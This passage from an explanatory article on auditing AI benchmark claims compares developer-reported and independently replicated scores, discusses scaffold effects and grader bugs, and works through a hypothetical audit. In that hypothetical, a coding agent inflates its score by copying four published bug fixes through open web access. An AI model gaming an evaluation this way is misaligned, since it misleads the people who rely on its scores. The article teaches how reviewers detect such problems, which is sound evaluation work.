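|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
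| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

No difference was significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is probably rare. That is reassuring, particularly because evaluators run this test in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that even the prompt wording and the randomness setting vary between programs.

The agreement rules out large exaggerations on this benchmark, but not small ones. A company could have added three points to any of these scores without failing the test. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and all seven together average 1.1 points higher. (Mistral's score is excluded because it came from an outside evaluator.) A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is at most a hint of exaggeration.

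Epoch and the companies used the same 198 questions, but Epoch's standard errors appear to include the chance variation from choosing those questions. For Opus 4.1, which scored 73.2%, the usual formula for a random sample of questions gives a standard error of √(0.732 × 0.268/198), or 3.1 points, close to Epoch's 3.2. Comparing results question by question would detect smaller differences, but companies would have to publish their models' answers.

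Agreement between a developer's score and Epoch AI's doesn't show that the model had never seen the questions or that the answer key is right, because a second run has the same weaknesses. It also doesn't show that the company's other scores are reliable. Epoch's score for Llama 4 Maverick agreed with Meta's, but Meta's former chief AI scientist said the company had "fudged" Llama 4 results. The comparison also leaves out a known disagreement, because Epoch chose only one model from each developer. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points.

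Agent benchmarks are harder to replicate because the scaffold matters more. The Center for AI Safety reran SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives every model only a command line. The companies had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but with Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, which suggests that the unfamiliar scaffold caused much of its deficit.

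Neither order is correct for every purpose. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both the company's set-up and a standard one and publish both scores at launch. ARC Prize did this for Astra.

A rerun may also test a different model without the reviewer knowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. So if a rerun gives a different score, the reviewer has to rule out such changes before calling the original score wrong. Reruns can also be expensive. Some agent benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which is why HAL mostly used single runs.

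### When the checker is wrong

In Kim's first attempt to audit DeepSWE, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim suspected the audit before the benchmark because 113 tasks were unlikely to have broken separately. Kim then found that the test machine lacked software the grader needed. If the missing software had affected only ten tasks, the mistake would have been much easier to miss and publish.

The first version of Liu's HAL audit, published in September 2026, contained a mistake. It counted a run as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the run's record, so it missed 73 Generalist runs in which those actions were in the middle. HAL's maintainers confirmed in October that the underlying fault existed, but this didn't confirm how large it was, and Liu didn't post the correction until November 2.

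Liu tested the new rule by rerunning the grader at the point where each conversation had ended, which reproduced the stored verdict in all 1,951 graded runs. The replay used for the ungraded runs was less exact: when tested on runs that already had a verdict, it matched that verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were runs that had originally passed but failed on replay, so the Generalist's corrected accuracy of 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

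Journalists and benchmark authors also make mistakes, so the published table is a better source for a score than an article or a post, even one by someone who helped create the test. TNW printed the mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores in its launch coverage and used them again in a second article, about human-level AI, before correcting both. TNW also noticed that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had given Astra's score with the Standard scaffold as 66% in a post, instead of the 62.7% in the table.

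### An invented claim, checked

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent solved 86% of a 50-task benchmark for $150, ahead of a rival's 80%. Each task is to fix a bug in public software.

The 86% score is consistent with a 50-task test, since it equals 43 tasks. The standard error is about five points, so a lead of three tasks could easily be chance. The reviewer learns from the footnotes that the company ran the test once, with its own scaffold and open web access. The rival's score came from a leaderboard that used an older grader.

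| Next check | What the reviewer finds | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Two reference solutions fail their own tests, so the reviewer drops both tasks, which the agent had failed | 43 of 48 (90%) | $150 |
| Trajectories | The agent copied four published fixes | 39 of 48 (81%) without copying | $150 |
| Logs | Two "failures" never reached the grader, and one of them passes when graded; the cost ratio is exactly 2 | 40 of 48 (83%) | $75 |
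| Independent run, web blocked | The agent solves three of the four tasks it had copied and fails two it had passed | 41 of 48 (85%) | $74 |

Before grading the two missing runs, the reviewer removes any actions logged as the grader's. Otherwise, replaying the runs could credit the agent with the reference solution.

The final 85% is almost the same as the announced 86%, even though the checks changed the status of six tasks, because the errors happened to cancel out. A rerun alone would therefore have seemed to confirm the original verdicts. It would have corrected the cost, but only if the reviewer took the price from the provider's bill instead of the same script.

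The lead over the rival is much less secure. When the reviewer grades the rival's saved runs with the current code, its score rises from 80% to 84%, one task behind the first agent's announced 86%. Before ranking the two agents, the reviewer still has to look for copied fixes in the rival's trajectories and run the rival with the web blocked. The leaderboard should then store the corrections with both sets of runs, so that the next person to download them doesn't use the uncorrected figures of 86%, 80% and $150.
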